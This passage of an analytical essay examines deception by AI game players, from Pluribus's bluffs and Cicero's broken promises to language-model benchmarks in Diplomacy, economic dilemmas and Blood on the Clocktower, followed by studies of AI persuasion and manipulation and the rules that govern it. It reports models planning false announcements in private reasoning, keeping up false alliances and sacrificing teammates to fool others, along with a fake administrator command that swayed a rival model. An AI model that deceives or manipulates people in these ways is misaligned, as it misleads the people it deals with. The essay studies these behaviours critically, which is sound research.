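
This is zero when q is one third. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent can safely fold and the player's good hands earn too little, but bluffing more often lets the opponent profit by always calling. Facebook AI noted in announcing Pluribus that a player who always bluffed would probably lose a lot of money. To keep this balance, Pluribus works out how it would play every hand it might hold before acting on the one it has.

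Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high win rate against players this skilled.

A poker bluff, unlike a broken promise, does not depend on trust. An opponent who knows that a third of such bets are bluffs still cannot profit from knowing it, because the bluffer is unpredictable. A stab in Diplomacy works best against someone who is confident that it will not happen and has moved units away as a result.

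The table compares what the programs learned from, with Cicero's two main parts listed separately.

| System | What its makers optimised it for | Human deceit it could copy | Misleading behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues' bargainers | Points from the deal, after imitating people | Probably little | Feigned interest in worthless items |
| Pluribus | Money won | None | Bets on weak hands |
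| Learned Deviator | Wins against Sanctioning Agents | No messages, but the underlying program had imitated human moves | Rare, late breaches of contract |
| Cicero's dialogue model | Predicting human messages | Plenty | Invented personal details and excuses |
| Cicero's planner | Expected score, with a small penalty for moves people would be unlikely to make | Betrayals in human orders, and the broken promises behind them | Promises dropped after a change of plan |

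Pluribus is the clearest evidence that a program can learn to mislead opponents without any human example, because misleading them helps it win. Cicero's false claim to be on the phone is evidence that a program can also say false things by imitating people, even when it gains nothing. Removing lies from the training data would therefore have addressed the imitation but not the incentive to mislead.

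### Cicero's incentives

Several features of Diplomacy favoured honesty. Cicero needed other players' support to grow, and for most of a game a betrayed neighbour had many turns left to retaliate. Orders became public after every turn, so players could always see when Cicero had broken a promise to them. Cicero's value function accounted for some of this pressure, since it reflected people's tendency to retaliate.

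The league where Meta tested Cicero removed much of the pressure to keep promises that might have come from outside a single game. Its human players played about three games each on average, and nearly half met Cicero only once. Usernames were hidden, so even regular players could not carry a grudge from one game to the next. Messages were also private, so players could not check what Cicero had promised anyone else.

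The fixed end in 1908 made betrayal even more attractive. In the earlier scoring example, a leader with 10 centres gained 7.1 percentage points by taking one centre from its ally. Past conversation could offset only about 4 points of that gain, even if it made keeping the truce a million times as likely as attacking. So if an attack on the last turn was sure to succeed and Cicero's units had nothing comparable to gain elsewhere, no realistic promise would have stopped it. Conversation could have prevented the attack only by keeping it off the planner's shortlist.

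Visible usernames and regular rematches would give human players a reason to protect their reputations. They would affect Cicero much less, because its planner scores only the current game and doesn't estimate how a broken promise will hurt it in the next one. Its opponents would be warier, which would change its forecasts, but Cicero would still break promises for the same small gains.

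## General language models in the same kind of game

Meta built Cicero only to play Diplomacy, but by 2025 general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT and Claude could play full-press Diplomacy from written instructions, without being trained for it. In these models, one network reads the position, chooses the orders and writes to the other players. There is no separate planner, and no filter compares messages with planned orders.

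### Playing from instructions alone

In June 2025, the media company Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, in which seven models from a pool of 18 played each game. Before each set of orders, a model could send up to five messages, either to individual rivals or to all players. The company reported that OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated the others, while Anthropic's Claude often preferred peace to victory. Xataka On's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play a Strategy Game* adds that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns, and that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when this guaranteed its defeat.

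If both descriptions are right, the rules alone don't determine how much a model lies, since the game gave both models the same incentives to betray. But these descriptions are impressions from watching games, and measuring how often a model breaks its word requires a consistent method of counting.

Alexander Duffy, who built Every's version, later developed a standard test. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns the board into text for the model. The text lists what lies next to each of the model's units, where the nearest enemies and supply centres are, and which orders are legal. The model also keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. If it still gives no usable answer after a retry, its units hold their positions.

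In the benchmark, the model under test always played France, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Each model played 20 games, which ran until 1925 at the latest, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Duffy and colleagues scored a game as

score = last year survived + centres held + (1925 − year of victory)

where the last term applies only to a winner, who also counts as surviving to 1925. A win in 1915 with 18 centres is therefore worth 18 points more than surviving to the end with 10.

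Larger models scored higher on average, though the margins of error overlapped. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, at first ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions in stages, eventually telling the model that holding never wins and that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards", and the share of holds fell to 24.1%. With the same instructions, Devstral-Small won nine games in ten as France, up from three. Results in this test therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model. The main benchmark used a plain prompt to avoid steering the models.

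In games without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, the other top scorer (p = 0.021), but when the players could talk, it scored only 0.65 more (p = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues suggest that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. This would make o3 quite unlike Cicero, whose planner gave up a truce for a small gain. The evidence is thin, however. Only one gap is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two gaps differ, and 20 games is a small sample for a game this variable.

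### Counting broken promises

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues took eight games from each of four models and used GPT-4o to judge them. One copy of GPT-4o searched France's messages for promises and, if there were several candidates, kept the one identified with the most confidence. Another copy then checked whether France's next orders fulfilled the promise, counting a failure to act as a breach. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises (35.2%) and Kimi-K2 the largest (51.2%).

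| Share of promises broken | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

"Defence" here covers non-aggression pacts, and "neutrality" covers promises not to interfere. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks about twice as often as Gemini did, and models often break those promises, but this explains little of the difference between the two models' rates of breaking promises. If Kimi-K2 had made Gemini's mix of promises and broken each kind as often as it actually did, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

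Duffy and colleagues think the models are beginning to understand the strategic consequences of promises, because they keep the ones that require them to give up little and break the ones that would restrict their moves. Inaction and mistakes could also explain part of the pattern. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and at least one of these models left more than half its units idle until the researchers rewrote its instructions. A promise of support fails if the ally changes its move or the model gets the order wrong, so clumsiness probably explains some of the 66% to 76%.

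The check on the judge does little to show that its judgments are accurate. Three judges agreed on 84% of 50 messages, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (Cohen's κ of 0.5). All three were GPT-4o at different randomness settings, so the figure measures how consistent GPT-4o is with itself, and a mistake it makes every time would count as agreement.

These rates are not comparable to the 0.76% that Wongkamjan and colleagues found for Cicero's messages to people. That figure is a share of all messages, including the many that promised nothing, while Duffy and colleagues counted only promises. Both studies compare messages with final orders, so they cannot separate planned lies from changes of mind.

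### Plans to mislead, in writing

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, separated the two. Instead of Diplomacy, they used six simpler games from economics, each with five players and ten rounds, and split every round into three stages. Each model first wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would announce. The models then took turns announcing an action to the others. After reading all the announcements, each model chose what to do. After each round, everyone saw the real choices, and each model rated how much it trusted the others.

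In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill. The reported payoffs fit a rule in which everyone starts with 3 points, and each expensive order gives 5 points to the person who placed it and takes 1.2 from every diner. A diner therefore always gains 3.8 points by ordering the expensive dish, but if all five do it, each ends up with 2 points instead of 3. A diner who wants the others to order the cheap dish has a reason to promise to order it too and then break the promise.

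The researchers called an announcement broken if the model then did something else, and measured

premeditation rate = broken announcements that already contradicted the private plan ÷ all broken announcements

Where models broke their announcements most often, this rate was above 90%, and the model had usually written down beforehand that it would say one thing and do another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everybody loses. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements there were premeditated. In the rest, it announced what it planned to do and then did otherwise.

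How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. The table gives a low and a high figure for each model when it played only with copies of itself.

| Model | Seldom broke announcements | Often broke announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, when the reward depends on the player who makes the least effort | 61.9%, in the Volunteer's Dilemma |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, in the same effort game | 96.7%, in the Diner's Dilemma |
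| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when players fish from a shared lake | 98.6%, when a bar is fun only if fewer than half go |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as the same model ranging from perfect honesty to near-total deviation. Their averages don't quite support that, since Claude had the perfect score and Llama had the 98.6%. But it is true of Claude in individual rounds, since it broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and only 6% in the second.

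Breaking an announcement doesn't always hurt the other players. Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Its copies averaged 2.99 points, almost the best they could do together. GPT-5.2 broke nearly as many, but its copies all ordered the expensive dish and got 2 points each. The study calls both behaviors deception, which groups a harmless mismatch with an attempt to exploit the other diners.

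The prompts also contributed to the premeditation figures. They included an instruction to maximise the model's outcome, an assurance that its plan would stay private, and separate questions about what it would do and what it would say. Each model then saw its plan again before making its final choice. So a model that might otherwise have broken its word without planning to was encouraged to plan the breach and then reminded to carry it out. The experiment shows that these models readily plan false announcements when prompts give them the opportunity, which is much more than anyone has shown for Cicero. But the 90% figure would be a poor guide to how they behave without such prompts.

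*The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis (Shi, 2026), supports this caution. In one-shot games that required models to make an announcement, the models that broke promises mostly did so without stating any awareness that they were deceiving. In a looser simulation, where agents gathered resources and could write what they liked, the premeditated deception consisted of withholding information. Checking individual messages misses such omissions, just as the filter that compared Cicero's messages with its plan could not flag a message Cicero never sent.

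Private text can be hard to interpret even when a model produces it freely. *Deception Scales* reports on four models playing So Long Sucker, a game in which a player must eventually betray an ally to win. It counts 107 cases in which private thoughts contradicted public statements: 41 for Gemini, 38 for Kimi, 19 for Qwen and 9 for GPT-OSS. But it also says that GPT-OSS never used the tool for recording private thoughts. Either the nine contradictions came from a source other than that tool or the count contains errors. Until it is clear which, the comparison between models is not reliable.

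### Which models believe what they hear

The results changed when Shi and colleagues mixed models in the same game. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama playing with four copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.82 points, while the others averaged 2.37. With four copies of Claude, it averaged 0.02 and the others averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered the expensive one anyway.

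The payoffs show roughly how often this happened. If the four others always order the expensive dish, Llama gets −1.8 points when it orders cheaply and 2 when it doesn't. Its average of 0.02 with Claude then means it ordered cheaply in about 52% of rounds, and its average of 0.82 with GPT-5.2 means about 31%. When Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else, the shares rose to about 55% and 47%. It scored lower when it heard more announcements, and ten rounds of seeing what the others really ordered did not close the gap.

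Claude and GPT-5.2 did not exploit each other. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, both truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, yet everyone still got 2 points a round. Players who can observe broken promises may push each other towards honesty without gaining any of the benefits of cooperation, and an honesty score alone would not show whether they had cooperated.

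Duffy and colleagues found that a language model playing Diplomacy sometimes fell for cruder manipulation. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a given method. They ran 20 trials of each method, with Mistral-Small playing all the other powers. Lies changed a rating from "enemy" to something better in 11% of attempts. Sincere apologies also worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The most effective method, at 31%, was a fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey Turkey. The experiment measured only stated attitudes after one round of talks, so it doesn't show whether Turkey's neighbours would have stopped attacking.

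Cicero had some protection against both problems because its planner discounted messages that went against the sender's interests. The network behind the anchor policy would have processed a fake command as another odd message, though nobody seems to have tried sending one.

### Keeping up a lie as a team

The games so far mostly test whether one model keeps its word. Blood on the Clocktower, a party game like Werewolf and Mafia, requires several players to sustain a lie together. A minority of players form the evil team and know one another. One of them, the Demon, kills a player each night. Each day all the players vote on whom to execute, and the good team wins if the Demon is executed. Every player has a role with a special power, and evil players usually pretend to have a role that belongs to the good team.

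Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 of these games, with copies of one model as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, came out 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on the Elo scale that chess uses for ratings. On that scale, the expected share of wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−430/400</sup>) ≈ 92%

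In one game, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role whose player learns who might be evil. An evil teammate whose power worked even after death privately suggested that the Demon accuse him, since he was "expendable". The good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, executed him. Another good player then used a power that reveals an executed player's role and found that he was evil. The good team had tested the Demon's claim against real evidence, but the evil team had sacrificed a player to produce that evidence. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

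In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. The village had found the Demon and was about to execute it, but an evil player had the power to take over the role. She noted in her private reasoning that the village "wouldn't have any way to know". She joined the accusers and proposed that if the game went on after the execution, the village should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. That player really was the Saint, whose execution gives the evil team an immediate win. The Saint agreed to the test, and the Demon used its last words to make the same argument.

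For these plots, the conspirators had to predict how the village would reason a day or more ahead and fit their own statements to it. The plots are strong evidence that current models can do this, but they don't show how often it works, because Patel picked them for being impressive, much as Park and colleagues picked their examples from Cicero's games. Each conspirator was also dealing with copies of itself, which may make a shared plan easier to follow than in a mixed team.

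The rating also doesn't measure skill at lying alone, because a model earns it in both the good and evil roles. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models have an advantage because they play the good role better, where they are more sceptical of isolated evidence, and that the two companies' models lie almost equally well. Blanco also reports that the project's website has published 538 games with every player's full reasoning, so researchers could count how many plots the evil teams formed and how many failed.

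### How these models differ from Cicero

| | Cicero | General models in these games |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the game | Human games, plus self-play for the planner | None, only instructions and a description of the position |
| Horizon | One turn of planning, then a value function that ignores messages | Plans in words that can span several turns, with no calculation of what they are worth |
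| Source of misleading statements | Changes of plan, imitation of players, and errors that the filters missed | Often a plan to mislead, though some broken promises may be mistakes |
| What an outsider can read | The exact orders it planned, without reasons | Reasons in English, which may not be what produced the choice |

The difference in planning horizon matters most for betrayal. Cicero could not plan to win an ally's trust this spring and exploit it next year, but a general model can write down such a plan, and Patel's conspirators carried out shorter versions. Duffy and colleagues also say their models timed betrayals in sophisticated ways, but they checked each promise only against the orders that immediately followed it, so their test can't show how far ahead a model had planned.

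Cicero's design allowed several innocent explanations for its broken promises. Most of them don't apply when a model in Shi and colleagues' experiment writes that it will announce the cheap dish to gain trust and then order the expensive one. The source of the deception is also different. No one trained these models specifically on the lies of Diplomacy players, although their training data included a great deal of human writing, which contains plenty of lies and advice on telling them.

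Cicero's logged plans are more dependable than a general model's private plans, because the program acted on them. A general model's plan may give reasons, which Cicero's don't, but it is more text from the same network that writes the announcements. Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported for this reason. They also show that its usefulness can vary widely. In some games, someone reading the private plans would have had advance notice of more than 90% of the broken announcements, but in the Volunteer's Dilemma they would have had notice of fewer than one in twenty of GPT-5.2's.

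### Strength against people

None of these experiments matched a general model against Cicero or strong human players. Duffy and colleagues mention two other Diplomacy programs based on language models, Richelieu and DipLLM, but both needed training for the game.

Success in the benchmark is weak evidence of how a model would do against experts. Its opponents were six copies of a small model that could win nine games in ten after a change of instructions. France is also a favourable seat, as the games among copies of Cicero showed. Patel's ratings have the same limit, because an Elo score measures a model only against the others in the pool.

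Results from Diplomacy games among programs may not predict how an agent will do against people. At the same talkative setting, Cicero scored about twice as much against agents that imitated people as it did against real people in the league. General models might do better against people than against each other, because they were trained on so much human writing, or they might do worse, if experts soon learn which appeals work on them. Testing this would require games in which people, Cicero and a current general model play together under the same time limit. Meta has released Cicero's code, so the main obstacle is recruiting enough strong players.

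## What Cicero shows about narrowness, agency and manipulation

Cicero was a narrow system, meaning one that can act competently in only a single domain. It could negotiate a joint attack on Burgundy in Diplomacy, but not the price of a used car. Someone could conclude from this either that narrow systems are too limited to manipulate anyone, or that they are dangerous, since even a board-game program misled people. Both conclusions treat the range of a system's tasks as a guide to its skill and its agency, meaning how far it chooses actions over time in pursuit of an objective.

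### Range, skill and agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI agents from 0 to 5 on four scales. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can do, and autonomy is how much it acts without outside direction. Goal complexity runs from a single aim pursued directly to many subgoals that the agent must balance. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people, so even an agent with full control of a simulated world scores only 3.

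Cicero is not one of the four systems they rate, but their reasons for how they rated AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, mostly apply to Cicero too.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cicero (by analogy) | 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
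| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Cicero played only Diplomacy and could not apply what it had learned to another game. It pursued a single goal, its expected score, through a long sequence of actions. Nobody approved its orders or messages during play, although people had to start the games and deal with technical failures, as they did for AlphaGo. Efficacy is the hardest property to rate. AlphaGo gets a 1 because it can affect only the game, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 because its replies can influence what people think and decide. Cicero's messages also influenced what people thought and decided, but only about the game.

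In the ratings, one system can be more general than another but less agentic. ChatGPT-3.5 is much more general than AlphaGo but less autonomous, and the Waymo car, which can only drive, scores higher than either chatbot on both autonomy and efficacy.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe a scale by Morris and colleagues for rating skill. A system is an "Expert" if it performs at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, where AlphaGo belongs. Cicero's league results were close to the top tenth, which makes it roughly an Expert at Diplomacy. It was much less impressive at persuasion, and persuaded people about half as often as they persuaded each other.

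AlphaGo and Cicero have almost the same profile on the four scales, although only Cicero needed other people's help to win. The scales are useful for deciding how much supervision a system needs. But they don't measure whether a system gains by changing what people do, which matters more for manipulation than anything in the table.

### Does narrowness make a system safe?

The reassuring view of narrow systems rests on an argument like this one:

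1. Manipulating people requires understanding them.
2. Understanding people requires broad knowledge of human life.
3. Narrow systems lack that knowledge.
4. Therefore narrow systems cannot manipulate people, and are safe in that respect.

The argument uses "understanding" to mean both predicting how people will respond and explaining why they respond that way. Manipulation may well require some ability to predict, and explanation may well take broad knowledge of human life. But a system can predict people's responses without being able to explain them, so the argument doesn't show that manipulation requires broad knowledge.

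Cicero shows that predicting what people will do doesn't require an account of their motives. It learned to predict Diplomacy players from a dataset of 125,261 games, by Bakhtin and colleagues' count. When England sent a bitter reply, the forecast probability of an English attack rose because bitter replies had come before attacks in those games. The forecast didn't require a concept of a grudge. Some misleading messages don't even require a prediction. The dialogue model produced Cicero's false but plausible excuse about being on the phone by imitation.

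A defender of the argument could reply that Cicero had a narrow task but learned from broad data. Its dialogue model was first trained on general internet text, which gave it some broad knowledge of how people talk. This is true, and nobody has shown that a program could learn to negotiate in fluent English from Diplomacy records alone. But a defender who says this keeps the second step of the argument by giving up the third. If a narrow system can contain a broadly trained model, its narrowness is not evidence that it lacks broad knowledge.

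Programs simpler than Cicero have also misled their opponents. Lewis and colleagues' bargaining agents feigned interest in worthless items, and Pluribus learned to bluff without human examples. Park and colleagues also cite AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, in which players see only part of the map. It learned to distract opponents by sending forces to places it was not going to attack. Feints and bluffs are not manipulation in the full sense, since the opponent expects them and nobody's trust is at stake. Still, they show that a program can exploit what an opponent believes without knowing anything about people outside the game.

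A better argument for the safety of narrow systems doesn't depend on social understanding. A narrow system can do harm only in its own domain. This is strongly reassuring for Cicero, because its domain was a board game, but in other cases how reassuring it is depends on the domain. A program that only sold high-interest loans would be about as narrow as Cicero, and its mistakes and tricks would cost people money.

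### Does Cicero show that narrow systems are dangerous?

One example is enough to show that a narrow system can mislead people, but not that narrow systems usually do or that the result is usually harmful. Most narrow systems, such as chess engines and programs that read X-rays, do tasks that don't involve persuading anyone.

Park and colleagues make a more limited claim, that deception is "especially likely to emerge" in systems trained to win games with a social element. This is plausible, since such games reward deception. But their survey, like their examples from Cicero's games, includes only cases of deception, so it is better evidence that such training can lead to deception than that it is likely to.

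Cicero is also a weak basis for predicting harm elsewhere. The people who played with it could lose only a game and a couple of hours, and everyone who plays Diplomacy expects some betrayal. That wariness probably made them harder to mislead than customers or patients, who also have more to lose if they are misled.

Cicero's modest persuasive skill also counts against the alarming reading. The evidence suggests that it won mostly because of its planner, although nobody measured how persuasive it was in Meta's league, where players didn't know a program was playing. If it had won by talking experienced players into bad moves, its success would be a warning about what a small language model can do to them.

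Part of Cicero's social skill came from its pretrained language model, which limits the alarming conclusion as much as the reassuring one. Cicero is therefore not evidence that dangerous social skill can grow out of narrow training. It does show how a developer can attach a broadly trained language model to a narrow objective. That took records of people talking and acting, a list of the actions open to each person, and a number to maximise. In Diplomacy, the rules supply the last two. Few real negotiations come with a complete list of legal moves, which is one reason the design doesn't transfer easily. But a business with logs of its sales conversations, a few products and a revenue figure for each customer would have something fairly close to all three.

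### Where the risk comes from

If the range of tasks a system can perform is a poor guide, it helps to look at the features that led Cicero to mislead people or would have made it easier. Cicero had five main ones, each to some degree.

| Source of risk | In Cicero | What would change without it |
|---|---|---|
| An objective that depends on other people's choices | The planner maximised expected score, which depended on other players' orders | Cicero would no longer choose proposals for its own benefit. It would still copy human falsehoods. |
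| A model of those people | Forecasts of each player's orders, learned from human games | Cicero could not estimate what a message would do to a player's orders, and it would play worse. |
| A channel to them | Private messages to six players at once | No promises or excuses. Misleading moves would still be possible. |
| Human examples to copy | Nearly 13 million messages, lies included | No borrowed excuses, but also no English. The incentive to mislead would remain. |
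| Weak penalties for being caught | Hidden usernames, few rematches, and a planner that ignored lasting distrust | Fewer broken promises, if the planner took the penalty into account. |

Deliberate steering requires the first three of these features together: a reason to influence people, some way to predict the effect, and a means of reaching them. The value-based filter, which scored candidate messages by their likely effect on the recipient, used all three. A program that has an objective but no way to reach people poses no such risk, and neither does one that models people well but gains nothing from what they do.

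Cicero needed only a way to send messages to copy what people say about their personal lives. Changing its incentives would therefore have done little to stop it from inventing a personal life of its own. Anyone who wanted to prevent that had to change the training data or filter the output.

Penalties are the easiest to get wrong, because they restrain only agents that take them into account. A bad reputation would not have deterred Cicero's planner, which scored one game at a time. The penalty for being caught can restrain a system like this only if it is part of the calculation the system uses to choose its actions.

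A system can have all five features while doing only one job, so generality isn't on the list. Generality can still make several of them worse. A general chatbot can talk to far more people, about subjects that matter more to them, and it has learned from far more human examples. It can also plan a deception over several turns, which Cicero could not.

### What makes AI persuasive outside games

The best evidence on persuasion in ordinary conversation comes from politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss political issues with language models, most of which were told to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 19 models and 707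 issues.

| Change to the system | Effect on opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Sending the reply that a second model rates most persuasive (open models) | +2.3 |
| Further training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not distinguishable from zero |
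| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |

A model's size mattered, but less than the training developers gave it afterwards. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their later training. On the study's trend line, a gain of 3.5 points would otherwise take roughly 160 times as much computing power. This estimate is rough because the trend was much weaker among models that companies had trained further with their own methods.

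Training a language model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations barely made it more persuasive. Selecting among candidate replies worked better. The model wrote at least 12 candidates, and a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion, picked the best. This method resembles Cicero's value-based filter, except that Cicero dropped its worst candidates and chose among the others at random. The method had no planner and no goal beyond the current conversation, so a system needs very little agency to become more persuasive.

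Having a second model choose among its replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. They may be right, but the second model was a version of GPT-4o. The experiment shows that a small model can write replies as persuasive as a large one's if a capable model chooses among them, but not that the whole system can be small.

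The results also weaken the idea that persuasion depends on understanding the individual deeply. Personal details added less than half a point on average. Techniques from psychology, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Providing information worked better. Across the different prompts, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

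Much of that information was false. Prompting the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods look like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. Cicero's broken promises arose in a similar way, from an objective that gave no weight to keeping them.

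These effects are not trivial, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. But the participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political arguments with a chatbot. They also measured opinions, which people can change without giving anything up.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also looked at behaviour. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one version, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other they instructed it not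 to deceive or invent facts.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only the hidden goal. The second figure suggests that a goal can lead a model to manipulate even without instructions to do so. However, the experiment did not test the model without a goal, so some of the 8.8% may reflect how Gemini normally argues, or errors by the language model that counted the tactics.

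More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. On public policy, both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On investments, the openly manipulative version was better at strengthening a view people already held, and both versions led more people to stake part of a bonus payment. On supplements, neither version had a detectable effect on what people did, and the less manipulative one was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on almost every measure.

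*Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King's (2026) summary for Google DeepMind, says that success in one domain does not predict success in another. A general model may therefore be able to discuss anything but be persuasive only on some topics. This is a reason to test both narrow and general systems in the settings where people will use them.

Developers can also train a model to refuse. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. In results from February 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. These are all general models, so their range of tasks can't explain the difference.

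### Where current rules draw the line

The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation and disclosure separately. Article 5 bans certain manipulative practices, including using subliminal techniques and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. They consider this too narrow for testing a model before release, because an attempt to bypass someone's judgement wrongs that person even if it fails.

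Article 50's disclosure rules include a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, regardless of a system's risk class, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The EU had amended the Act days earlier, through a regulation that the law firm COBALT dates to 27 July. The amendment postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, but left Article 50 largely unchanged.

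One part of Article 50 did get a delay, which gave companies with systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking synthetic text, images and sound. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that this extension never covered systems that interact directly with people. The amendment also added two bans to Article 5, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) shows that they concern sexual images made without consent and child abuse material.

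Google's rules for its own models take a different approach, using a threshold for harmful manipulation that Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in September of that year. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. Reaching the threshold triggers stronger security and a review before release. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it to change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of a current model.

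| Rule | What brings a system under it | Does generality matter? | Would it cover a program like Cicero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | No | No, because players lose only a game |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Direct interaction with people | No | Yes, unless an exemption for research applies |
| Google's threshold | Severe harm from misuse of a frontier model | Not in the definition, but frontier models are general | No |

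The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary, also addresses harmful manipulation, and there generality matters by definition.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act would have made the most difference to Cicero. A company that offered the program to European players today would have to tell them they were dealing with an AI, however limited its abilities. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so Meta might still have been able to enter Cicero in the league without telling the other players.

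Google's threshold leaves out cases like Cicero's for a second reason, which is that it concerns misuse, where someone uses a model's persuasive ability to do harm. No outsider misused Cicero. It misled people while trying to win, as its developers had built it to do. Google has a separate category for models that act against human control, but the threshold there concerns whether a model can get around oversight, which Cicero never had to do.

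Park and colleagues instead want regulators to treat any AI system capable of deception, special-use or general, as high-risk or unacceptable. This rule has the advantage of not depending on how general a system is, but it covers too much. It would require risk assessments, record-keeping and human oversight for Pluribus, a poker program, because it can bluff. A rule that also considered what people stand to lose would exclude Pluribus but still cover a narrow system that handles people's savings.

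Suppose a lender built a sales chatbot from a small open model and a second model that picked the most persuasive replies. The chatbot could be as narrow as Cicero, but its customers would be risking their own money. In the EU, the lender would have to let customers know they were talking to a machine. The ban on manipulation would apply only if the chatbot's methods fell under Article 5 and significant harm was at least likely. Google's threshold would not apply, since the framework covers only Google's own models.
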